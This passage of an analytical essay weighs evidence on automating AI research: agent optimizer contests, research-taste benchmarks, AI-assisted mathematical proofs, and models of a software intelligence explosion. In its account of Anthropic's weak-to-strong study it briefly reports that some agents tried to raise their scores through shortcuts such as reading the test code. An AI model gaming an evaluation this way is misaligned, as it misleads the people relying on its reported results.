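Fable 5 reduced the number of steps by a factor of 1.21, about the size of one small multiplier on Amodei's scale. It took 8.7 days and made nearly half of the log gain on the first day. The saving in compute may be smaller, because the contest doesn't count the extra work a more complicated optimizer does in each step.

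In May, when GPT-5.5 could see what other contestants had published, it got down to 2,950 steps. In August, without that access, it got down only to 3,234. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the August run lasted about a day and had to pass a stricter check. Still, much of what it achieved in May probably came from building on other people's ideas.

Nearly all the models found the same useful ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. They differed mostly in how they ran experiments. Weaker models rejected an idea after one unlucky run or a crash caused by their own bug. Stronger ones repeated tests with borderline results, returned to rejected ideas after changing the rest of the recipe, and removed parts that no longer helped. Fable 5 also tested pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together, which a strict keep-or-discard rule would have prevented.

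The ranking of models with similar scores means little, because two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after a day. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one.

On the original speedrun, which measures training time, METR found that four of the 77 records up to March 2026 credited an AI agent alongside a person. One agent noticed that the software had been silently ignoring a setting for months. METR judged none of the four to be a deep idea, but a random selection of recent human records would be about as modest.

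In June 2026, the startup Recursive used an automated research system to lower the speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to a conference summary by AI Engineer (2026). The 2.8% gain is about twice the average for records 22 to 77. The same system did better in a contest, based on Karpathy's autoresearch, to reach the lowest loss on a small budget. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports a 1.3x speedup over the previous best. Part of the method gave attention extra information about pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, and the speedrun already used a related idea for pairs.

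### Do more varied ideas help?

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) studied how much the variety of an agent's ideas matters. They used 11,000 runs of agents built on six different language models, which worked on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a data science contest website. The runs took 264,000 GPU-hours, or about 24 per run.

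At the start of a run, each agent drew up to five plans for solving the task. Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured diversity as the entropy of the kinds of model in these plans,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of plans that use model type i. An agent that divides its plans equally among eight types has an entropy of 3, and one that uses 16 types equally has an entropy of 4.

Agents with more varied plans won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. But the language models fell into two groups, and the more capable group also had more varied plans, so the correlation could reflect general ability alone.

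To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the instructions for one language model, DeepSeek R1, so that they asked for similar plans instead of encouraging varied ones. On 22 of the competitions, the share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search procedure and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

Around half of this drop came from two competitions about converting written text to its spoken form. The agents with similar plans kept trying the same model, T5, and running out of time. The agents with varied plans sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other plans to try. So diversity helped largely because it made agents less likely to get stuck on something they couldn't implement. This is a good reason to want varied ideas, but it isn't evidence that variety leads to rare, large discoveries. The diversity measure also records only which known type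 of model an agent chose, so it would miss a new idea within a familiar type.

The software that organises an agent's work also affects diversity. With the same language model, o3, one system used either decision trees or a standard image network in 70% of its plans, while another spread about the same share over four kinds of model. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports a similar effect on originality, based on a comparison of several ways of generating research ideas. Complete "AI scientist" systems, which also run the experiments and report the results, produced the most feasible ideas, but one of them, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, produced the least original ones. The paper's own method produced more original ideas than that system, and its ideas won more head-to-head comparisons when an agent carried them out.

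### What AI companies have reported

Experiments on small public models don't show whether AI can improve the training of leading ones. In 2025, Google DeepMind published some of the clearest figures on this question, for a system called AlphaEvolve. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system uses good versions as starting points for further changes. Unlike autoresearch, AlphaEvolve keeps many versions at once.

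AlphaEvolve made one of the calculations used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so that calculation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which freed up 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and simplified a circuit in a future version of Google's AI chip. The software and hardware it improved were already highly optimised, and at Google's scale even 1% is worth a lot of money. But these improvements run the same calculations more efficiently and don't change how the models learn.

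Companies' tests on small problems sometimes show much larger gains. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* cites an Anthropic report in which Claude made training code about 52 times faster. Prime Intellect notes that Anthropic's test of automated AI research uses a model trained on ordinary processors rather than specialised AI chips. If the 52x figure comes from that test, as seems likely, it probably depends heavily on how slow the original code was. Code that a large team has spent years optimising is unlikely to speed up by anything close to 52x.

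Anthropic has also reported a large gain in alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They scored each method by how much it closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the fully trained strong model. According to *Paper-to-Agent + Autonomous Experimentation*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% of the gap in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had closed 23% in seven days.

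Despite its high score, the best method gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a model at production scale. Some agents had also tried to get a high score through shortcuts, such as reading the test code. The baseline was a week of work by two people, which is much weaker than years of work by a whole field, so there may have been more left to find.

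### The agents, the workflow or the baseline?

The gains are small in large part because the baseline is already well tuned. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent saw its gains shrink from several points to fractions of a point within 42 ideas, while the underlying model stayed the same. People face the same problem, since records 22 to 77 of the speedrun improved training time by an average of only 1.3% each. A strict keep-or-discard rule can't be the only cause, because AlphaEvolve doesn't follow one and its gains for Google were also small.

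METR considers it plausible that agents can find good solutions to textbook problems but can't improve highly optimised frontier algorithms. Large gains on a weak baseline therefore don't show that an agent could make large discoveries, and small gains on a strong baseline don't rule it out.

Still, the agents missed some improvements. After their 10,000 runs on the optimizer contest, people lowered the record by another 11% in about three months, perhaps with some help from AI. In a separate test that Prime Intellect cites, agents with less than three days and no internet access recovered under 10% of the progress people had made on the speedrun in five months.

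Better models get further with the same workflow and baseline, as the range from 8% to 82% in the August experiment shows, but they do so by collecting more of the same kind of improvement. So far, this is evidence that progress in AI raises the number of small gains an agent can find. There isn't yet evidence here that it raises the size of the largest gain. Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether the lack of new ideas comes from the contest or from a limit of the models.

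Separating the two would require a problem with a large possible improvement that is new to the agent. An agent that started from an LSTM could recall the Transformer, which appears throughout its training data. Safdar and Saadeldin tried to limit such recall by choosing an unusual architecture, but the largest gain still came from a component the agent would have known from ordinary Transformers.

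## Research taste and ideas that change a field

Two labs with the same chips can run the same number of experiments and learn very different amounts. Research taste accounts for much of the difference, so it multiplies the value of each experiment. The agents that ran thousands of experiments for small gains might have benefited more from better taste than from more runs.

Research taste includes predicting results, ranking proposals and conceiving new approaches, and a researcher can be good at one of these and bad at another. Someone who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. If a lab's staff could confidently predict the results of half their planned runs, skipping those runs would double what the lab learns from its compute.

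Ranking matters when a lab has more ideas than it can test. Suppose it has 1,000 proposals, 10 of them good, and can test 10. If it chooses at random, it finds 0.1 good ideas on average. Someone whose choices are ten times as likely to be good finds one on average, and a perfect judge finds all ten.

But even a perfect judge of research ideas can't find a good one in a list that has none. Someone has to think of the new approach first, and a multiplier is a poor way to model that skill. If an AI system would never think of replacing the LSTM, making it ten times better at ranking its own proposals would not lead it to the Transformer.

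### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of how AI will automate its own development, treats taste and coding as separate abilities. Better coding lets a lab implement experiments faster, while better taste helps it set directions, select experiments and learn from them. In the forecast, AI first automates coding, then matches the taste of the best human researcher, and then improves itself without human researchers.

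Once AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less, because the lab runs short of compute for experiments. The AI Futures Project therefore expects research taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more hardware.

The model multiplies taste by experiment throughput to get research effort. It assigns the median human researcher a taste of 1x and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile 3.7x. Taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation multiplies it by about 1.5. Because the model assumes diminishing returns to compute, a lab would need more than seven times as much compute for experiments to match a 3.7x improvement in taste.

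The model calculates a lab's overall taste as the average over its researchers, with AI replacing anyone it outperforms. One critic objected that this understates the contribution of top researchers, because they set the direction for everyone else. In a lab of 1,000 people, average taste is about 1.09x, and replacing one 3.7x researcher with an average one lowers it by a quarter of a percent. If that researcher chose the topics of half the experiments, the lab's taste would be about 2.4x, and losing them would cut it by more than half.

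The method of averaging also affects how good an AI system's taste must be before it helps much. Under the simple average, an AI system with median taste raises the lab's taste by about 12%, because it replaces the weaker half of the staff. If one top researcher directs half of the experiments, the same system adds only about 3%, and the large improvement comes when AI has better taste than that researcher. One of the model's creators replied that they had planned to replace the average but ran out of time, and that a more faithful version would have to model the compute budget of each person and AI system.

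AI's taste in the model rises as a power of effective compute. Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and let β measure how much harder further progress becomes as software improves. If hardware and experiment throughput stay fixed, software efficiency S grows at a percentage rate proportional to

S^(m − β).

When m is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, purely because taste is improving. If m − β is 0.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If it is −0.2, each takes 15% longer. With the parameters that Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, considers most plausible, there is a 38% chance that taste alone is enough to accelerate progress.

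Such a forecast has to extend the human scale far beyond any human. The formula gives a taste of about 45x at nine standard deviations above the median. Nobody knows whether ideas that much better exist. The model includes an upper limit on taste, but that limit is also a guess.

### Kokotajlo's argument for runaway taste

Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's creators, argues separately that AI could far exceed human taste. He estimates that the gap between the very best researchers and those at the 90th percentile is perhaps a factor of ten, depending on the field. He argues that the causes of this gap must be small, because both groups have nearly the same brain size, genes and amount of experience. The distribution also shows no sign of running into a limit.

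A population trillions of times larger than ours should therefore include people with brains much like ours but taste at least ten times better than that of today's best researchers. AI systems can differ from human brains far more than people differ from each other, for example in size and experience, so the best possible systems should have even better taste. With better taste, a lab needs fewer experiments to make the same progress, including progress on taste itself. If the second doubling of taste takes less time than the first, the process keeps accelerating until something stops it. Kokotajlo calls this a "Tastularity".

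The tenfold gap is much larger than the one in the AI Futures Model, where a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has only about 2.2 times the taste of one at the 90th. A tenfold gap in that model would put the better researcher nearly seven standard deviations above the median, rarer than one person in 100 billion. Either the model's distribution has too thin a tail or much of the gap that Kokotajlo sees has causes other than taste. These could include luck, and the better colleagues and additional compute that early success brings.

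Even if the gap is entirely due to taste, it shows only that better researchers are possible. We don't know which of the small differences between brains matter, so we can't simply give an AI system more of them. The argument suggests there is a lot of room for improvement, but the acceleration depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

Another objection is that taste comes largely from experience in a particular field and becomes outdated as the field moves on. If so, an AI system that has seen only a few very large training runs can't develop good taste about them by reasoning alone. This counts against Kokotajlo's suggestion that, with enough taste, researchers could learn everything they need from experiments that others have already run.

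A researcher who replied to Kokotajlo was more optimistic about training. A lab could have an AI system predict the results of tens of thousands of small and large experiments, more than any person could practise on, and then correct it with the actual results. The lab could then skip experiments whose results the system could already predict. But this would mainly teach the system to predict results, and no comparable set of answers exists for learning to come up with new approaches.

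### Can AI tell good proposals from bad ones?

TastyBench tests whether language models can predict how influential a paper will be from a description of its idea. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for math, coding or reasoning. It ranked these by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, over the first 15 months. One language model extracted the core idea from each abstract, leaving out the results. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs to produce a second ranking.

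Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and several weaker models were all about equally bad at this with each of three prompts. Longer summaries of the methods didn't help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could read the full introductions and methods sections, its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.525, but these sections often discuss the results.

Citation velocity is a weak proxy for an idea's value. It can depend on who published the paper and how fashionable the topic was, and it favours methods that other people can use immediately. A method like multi-query attention, which became important only once models grew, would look unimpressive after 15 months. The test also included only papers with at least 20 citations, which excluded most bad ideas. With only 38 papers, chance alone often produces a correlation of about 0.16 in either direction. The researchers conclude that the models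 don't have superhuman taste, but they don't claim that the models are worse than people.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton used researchers' opinions instead of citations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

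Before discussion, the researchers' preferences between two proposals matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68% only after discussion and only for judgments the researchers felt strongly confident about. Agreement was 49% after discussion when all judgments were counted, and 59% for strongly confident judgments made without discussion.

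Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. The other 18 models' agreement rates were statistically indistinguishable from chance, even at maximum effort.

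Fable 5's lead is small. With 92 pairs, the standard deviation from guessing is about 5 percentage points, so 60% is about two standard deviations above chance, which the best of 19 guessing models could easily reach. The improvement with effort is somewhat better evidence of real ability, because Fable 5 showed almost the same improvement, from 46% to 58%, when it had to score each proposal separately.

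Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that answered the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the models judged only about three more pairs correctly.

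Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would work, so the benchmark measures agreement with experts. An AI system that correctly preferred an unusual idea would lose points if the experts disliked it. The experts initially agreed little with one another, which suggests that ranking proposals is hard for people, at least in AI safety, where many questions have no clear measure of success.

### Choosing the next step

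Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of smaller, more frequent decisions. In its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026, Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. It showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

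Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. A fair comparison would also include moments when they had chosen well. The 13-point increase is more informative, but each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, and the judge may give higher ratings to answers that resemble its own.

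Anthropic still says that, for now, people have better research taste than AI. It argues that AI progress could accelerate even if that never changes, because ideas such as the Transformer and mixture-of-experts models arrive years apart and most work in between is incremental. But rare ideas can account for most of the progress, as the Transformer does in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of pretraining.

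### Large ideas in mathematics

The experiments on AI training didn't produce a fundamentally new method, but that doesn't mean AI can't have large ideas. In 2026, AI systems solved famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and some of the solutions rely on ideas that surprised specialists.

One example is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and a standard hypothesis held that no method could lower the exponent. A similar hypothesis held that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points takes about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses by reducing the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and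 Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month.

Computer scientists had used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard, so refuting them matters a lot to the field. But the direct saving in compute is tiny: for a list of a billion numbers, reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method adds no overhead. An idea can therefore change a field and still have a compute-equivalent gain of almost exactly 1x.

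In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented an algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points in a network. It makes no random choices, and the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Whether this was possible had been an open question for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the three researchers credited the main ideas entirely to an AI model, OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, whose work they had checked, simplified and clarified.

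OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture may be the clearest example of a strange new idea. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years. She found the write-up almost impossible to read without AI help. She says the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code" unlike the standard ones.

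The Riemann hypothesis, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out, had been open since 1859. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (quoted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis together with Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines long (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*) and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

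In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge gives important parts of the credit to both himself and Claude. He decided to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. Claude then contributed dozens of steps that amazed him. For example, the argument repeatedly applies an operation called a theta lift, and Claude suggested that a sum of length X needed a chain of √X theta lifts.

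In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) concludes that current AI could not have found the proof alone. That may be right for this proof, but the spanning-tree algorithm needed much less human guidance. These cases don't seem to support the claim that the decisive idea always comes from a person.

People chose most of the problems. Alpöge, who used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July, thanked another mathematician for suggesting the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In one partial exception, someone asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it proved something else along the way and offered, unprompted, to write it up as a paper. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product that extends earlier mathematicians' ideas.

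It can also be hard for outsiders to tell who chose the approach. Before OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had started on it after learning which method he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied the allegations.

### From proofs to training methods

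Fable 5's results varied widely between tasks. In July it helped disprove a decades-old conjecture. In August it got further than any other AI model in Prime Intellect's optimizer contest, but by collecting small gains. On TASTE, it was barely better than chance at ranking proposals. Alpöge could suggest approaches in the mathematics work, while no expert did so in the contest. Still, being able to solve a hard problem evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement about which research is worth doing.

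A famous conjecture gives researchers a precise target that many experts already consider important. Before 2017, researchers had no equivalent conjecture that a network using only attention to move information between tokens would beat the LSTM, so thinking of that possibility was a large part of the discovery. "Find a method that reaches the same loss with less compute" is also a clear goal, but it leaves open which of many possible changes to try.

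Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Marcus is sceptical because the proof relied on Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and few other fields have such precise ways to check answers. Training methods can be tested clearly by measuring a model's loss, but the test may have to be very large.

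A proof that passes Lean's checks doesn't need to be tested again at a larger scale, and later attempts can safely build on proven intermediate results. A training method that helps small models, however, may not help large ones. AI systems can therefore explore strange ideas in mathematics with much less risk of building on a false success than in AI research.

The Transformer is fairly similar to the mathematical cases in this respect, because a well-tuned version shows its advantage even in tiny models. If another architecture like it exists, the 2026 results make it considerably more plausible that an AI system could think of it and recognise its value. Those results are weaker evidence about methods like reasoning training, which may show no benefit in a small model.

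When an idea's benefit shows up only in a large run, a lab has to choose well which ideas to test, as well as come up with good ones. Suppose a lab has 20 unusual proposals, only one of which works at full size. Small tests can't tell them apart, and the lab has enough compute for two large runs. If it chooses at random, it has a 10% chance of finding the good one. If AI then produces 200 such proposals, ten of which work, the lab's chance of finding a good one is still about 10%. With only two runs, the longer list helps only if the lab gets better at choosing what to test.

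We also mostly see the successful proofs. A company could have tried thousands of problems and published only the ones its models solved. Those results would still be impressive, but the same success rate would be far less useful in a field where each attempt needs a large training run. Williams thinks solving the Riemann hypothesis may resemble the mathematical work needed to improve AI models, and that faster progress could follow, but adds that nobody knows.

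### Why automation could favour nearby ideas

Even a lab that can find unusual ideas may not have a good reason to pursue them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) studies this with an economic model in which firms innovate by combining existing ideas and choose how different those ideas should be. Combining distant ideas succeeds less often but produces larger advances and higher profits. A successful firm has a monopoly until another innovation replaces its own.

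In the model, AI does some of the research tasks and people do the rest. AI makes it easier to combine any ideas, especially distant ones, so at first automation encourages firms to be more ambitious. But it also helps their competitors, so innovations arrive faster, each monopoly ends sooner, and the expected reward for a risky, distant combination falls. Under certain conditions, once AI does more than some threshold share of the tasks, this effect outweighs the first and firms turn to nearby ideas.

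Overall progress can still speed up, because smaller innovations arrive more often. But growth can slow if firms retreat to nearby ideas quickly enough. Bazzichi and colleagues also identify conditions under which firms are too cautious from society's point of view. One reason is that a distant discovery gives later researchers more to build on, and the firm that made it doesn't get paid for that.

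Two models by the economist Joshua Gans, which Bazzichi and colleagues discuss, predict almost the reverse order. Moderately capable AI makes it easier to work in familiar areas, so scientists do more incremental research. They move to more novel work only when AI is sufficiently capable. The predictions differ partly because Gans focuses on how well AI can fill gaps between known results, while Bazzichi and colleagues focus on competition.

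The evidence from actual research is also mixed. One study in the review found that natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. Another found that AlphaFold2 increased research on proteins whose structures had been unavailable. AI can apparently move research toward neglected topics when it supplies information they lacked.

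Large ideas may not have to combine distant ones, either. The review cites a study by Kaplan and Vakili, which found that patents that started new topics tended to come from local search, meaning work close to what the inventors already knew. The Transformer fits this pattern fairly well, since translation systems already used attention.

An AI company has less reason to spend a year developing a new architecture if rivals can copy it within months. Secrecy would make the company's lead last longer. A company with thousands of agents could also assign a few to ideas far from current methods while the rest worked on small improvements, but it would have to give those ideas enough compute for a fair test.

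## What each pattern implies for the pace of automated research

How much a lab loses by staying close to current methods depends on how many improvements those methods have left. It also depends on whether each improvement speeds up the next by making AI able to do more of the research.

### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, summarize this feedback loop with one number, r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total amount of research ever done in the field doubles once.

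They illustrate the loop with an AI system that can replace one human researcher and writes one paper a month. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, and so two months. The same chips can then run two copies. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two copies need three months to write the next six papers, and four copies then need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and in the model an infinite number of doublings would fit into eight months.

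The tipping point is r = 1. If efficiency grows in proportion to E^r, where E is cumulative research, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Twice as many automated researchers do the work, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last if r = 0.7, and 37% less time if r = 3. A software intelligence explosion therefore needs r above 1 and ends when r drops below 1. That must eventually happen, because any software can do only so much on a fixed set of chips.

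Progress can be fast for a while even below the threshold. If the first doubling takes a month, r = 0.7 still gives five doublings, or a 32x gain, in about ten months.

### Estimates on both sides of the threshold

Nobody has observed this loop with AI doing all the research, so researchers estimate r from the human record. They compare how fast software efficiency grew with how fast research effort grew. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did this for several fields, as did Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their results next to a newer estimate:

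| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate from Ho and Whitfill's central estimates that progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. Davidson and Houlden think an explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and they see about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

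AI doesn't do all the research yet. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for an explosion but are probably getting close.

The estimates of r are weak, as Ho and Whitfill themselves stress. They measure research effort by counting the people who have published in a field, which undercounts it if ideas come from neighbouring fields.

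A more serious problem is that training compute grew quickly throughout the period. Some of the measured efficiency gains came from using the Transformer in larger runs, but these estimates attribute them to research. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), r would be halved if algorithmic progress were half as fast at constant training compute, and this "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Forethought's notes on scale dependence give doubling times of 7 months with growing budgets and 13 months with a fixed one. Adjusting for this difference lowers the estimate of r for language models from 1.89 to 1.02, almost exactly the threshold, and Tadepalli's estimate from 1.07 to about 0.6. The adjustment to Tadepalli's estimate may be too large, since one of the four growth rates behind it already excludes scale-dependent gains.

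Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, also makes a correction in the opposite direction. Several estimates of r assume that efficiency grows 3x a year, while Ho's best guess is 10x. That is about twice as fast on a log scale, so r would double if the estimate of research effort stayed the same. The two corrections nearly cancel. Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely, because compute bottlenecks are probably strong, but still gives about a 15% chance to something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

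### When more researchers can't replace better ones

Using a single r means treating the number of researchers and their ability as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If large discoveries need a kind of thinking that AI systems can't yet do, running more copies of those systems won't produce such discoveries.

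In Tadepalli's model, an explosion therefore requires two things. Efficiency has to grow fast enough to keep adding automated researchers, and the share of research tasks that AI can do has to grow fast enough that the remaining human tasks don't limit overall progress. With efficiency gains alone, a huge automated workforce would be slowed by the tasks that only humans can do. If AI could do more of the tasks but efficiency didn't improve, the same chips would have to be spread over more work.

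In the model, research output has a ceiling if people still have to do some of the tasks, even when AI labour is unlimited. If people have to do 10% of the tasks, output can rise at most about 370-fold under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well more work on one task makes up for less on another. If the tasks can't make up for each other at all, output can rise at most tenfold.

Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency grows accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

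The finding that AI's range of tasks is growing fast enough depends on measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. Under the central assumptions, each doubling of the task length AI can handle automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Time seems a reasonable measure of difficulty for implementing an optimizer, but it may not suit discovering a new approach, which could take an afternoon once somebody asks the right question. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need and counts superhuman research taste only as a gain in efficiency.

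### An argument for a smaller speed-up

The evidence on the sizes of innovations suggests a reason to expect less from automation than the number of experiments implies:

1. A few large innovations produced most past gains.
2. A few large innovations will produce most future gains.
3. AI speeds up refinements more than it speeds up new approaches.
4. Automation will therefore speed up progress much less than it increases the number of experiments.

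The claim about the past fits the pretraining record, in which two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed log gain. But that record leaves out post-training and most of the improvement in data. Ho points out that AI kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent innovations do. If much of the better data came from thousands of small decisions, progress as a whole was less concentrated than progress in pretraining. In that case, Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many data improvements by trial and error matters a great deal. Ho also raises the possibility that better training environments alone could drive an explosion.

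Data work may get harder. Forethought argues that past improvements mostly extracted quality that already existed, by filtering out bad text or paying experts to write down what they knew. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to construct better examples than any it has seen, which takes a lot of thinking and therefore compute. Forethought expects this to slow every stage of progress by a similar factor, so if each step would otherwise have taken less time than the last, it still would.

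Whether future gains will be concentrated depends partly on automation. The historical shares reflect what human researchers had time to try. If refinements used to supply 12% of each year's log gain, and AI made them arrive ten times faster while everything else stayed the same, they would then supply 58%, and progress would be much less concentrated than before.

Forethought's notes on scale dependence give another reason not to extend the past pattern. Larger budgets may open new pools of ideas that bring no benefit in smaller runs, and nobody knows how many ideas the next pool holds or how large they are. This can support either side of the debate about an explosion. Past progress would have been slower at fixed compute, which suggests that future progress at fixed compute will be slow too. But if an explosion began after budgets had grown from 10^27 to 10^32 FLOP, AI systems might find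 many algorithms that were useless at smaller scales, and the historical rate would be a poor guide to how fast they could go.

The claim that AI favours refinements has the most direct support. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that automatically carried out language models' research ideas and used the results to train one of the models, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ones. Training improved the average idea but not the best one, and the model settled on a few easy ideas. Finding rare large gains requires improving the best idea rather than the average.

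But that model was small. In a separate test without such training, where the search kept modifying its best ideas, Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to level off early. The mathematical results of 2026 are a stronger objection, since some proofs contain ideas that surprised specialists. AI's weak scores at ranking research proposals are evidence on the other side. Today's gap between refinements and new approaches is fairly well supported, but the evidence that it will persist is much weaker.

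Forethought suggests that it might persist because of a "paradigm tax". AI systems learn about the Transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. A new architecture would start with only a handful of papers, so an AI system that matched human researchers on the Transformer might fall below them on the new architecture. A lab could generate practice material, at some cost, or avoid new approaches that aren't worth the trouble. Either choice slows progress, but Forethought expects the problem to disappear once AI can learn from as few examples as people do.

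Even if all this is right, progress could still accelerate enormously without keeping pace with the number of experiments. For example, a lab might run a thousand times as many experiments and progress ten times as fast.

### A two-channel illustration

The following numbers are illustrative, and none of them is a forecast. Suppose refinements supply a share s of each year's log gain, and AI makes them arrive k times as fast. Everything else continues at its old pace. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

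sk + (1 − s).

| Share from refinements (s) | k = 10 | k = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% | 2.1x | 12.9x |
| 60% | 6.4x | 60.4x |
| 100% | 10x | 100x |

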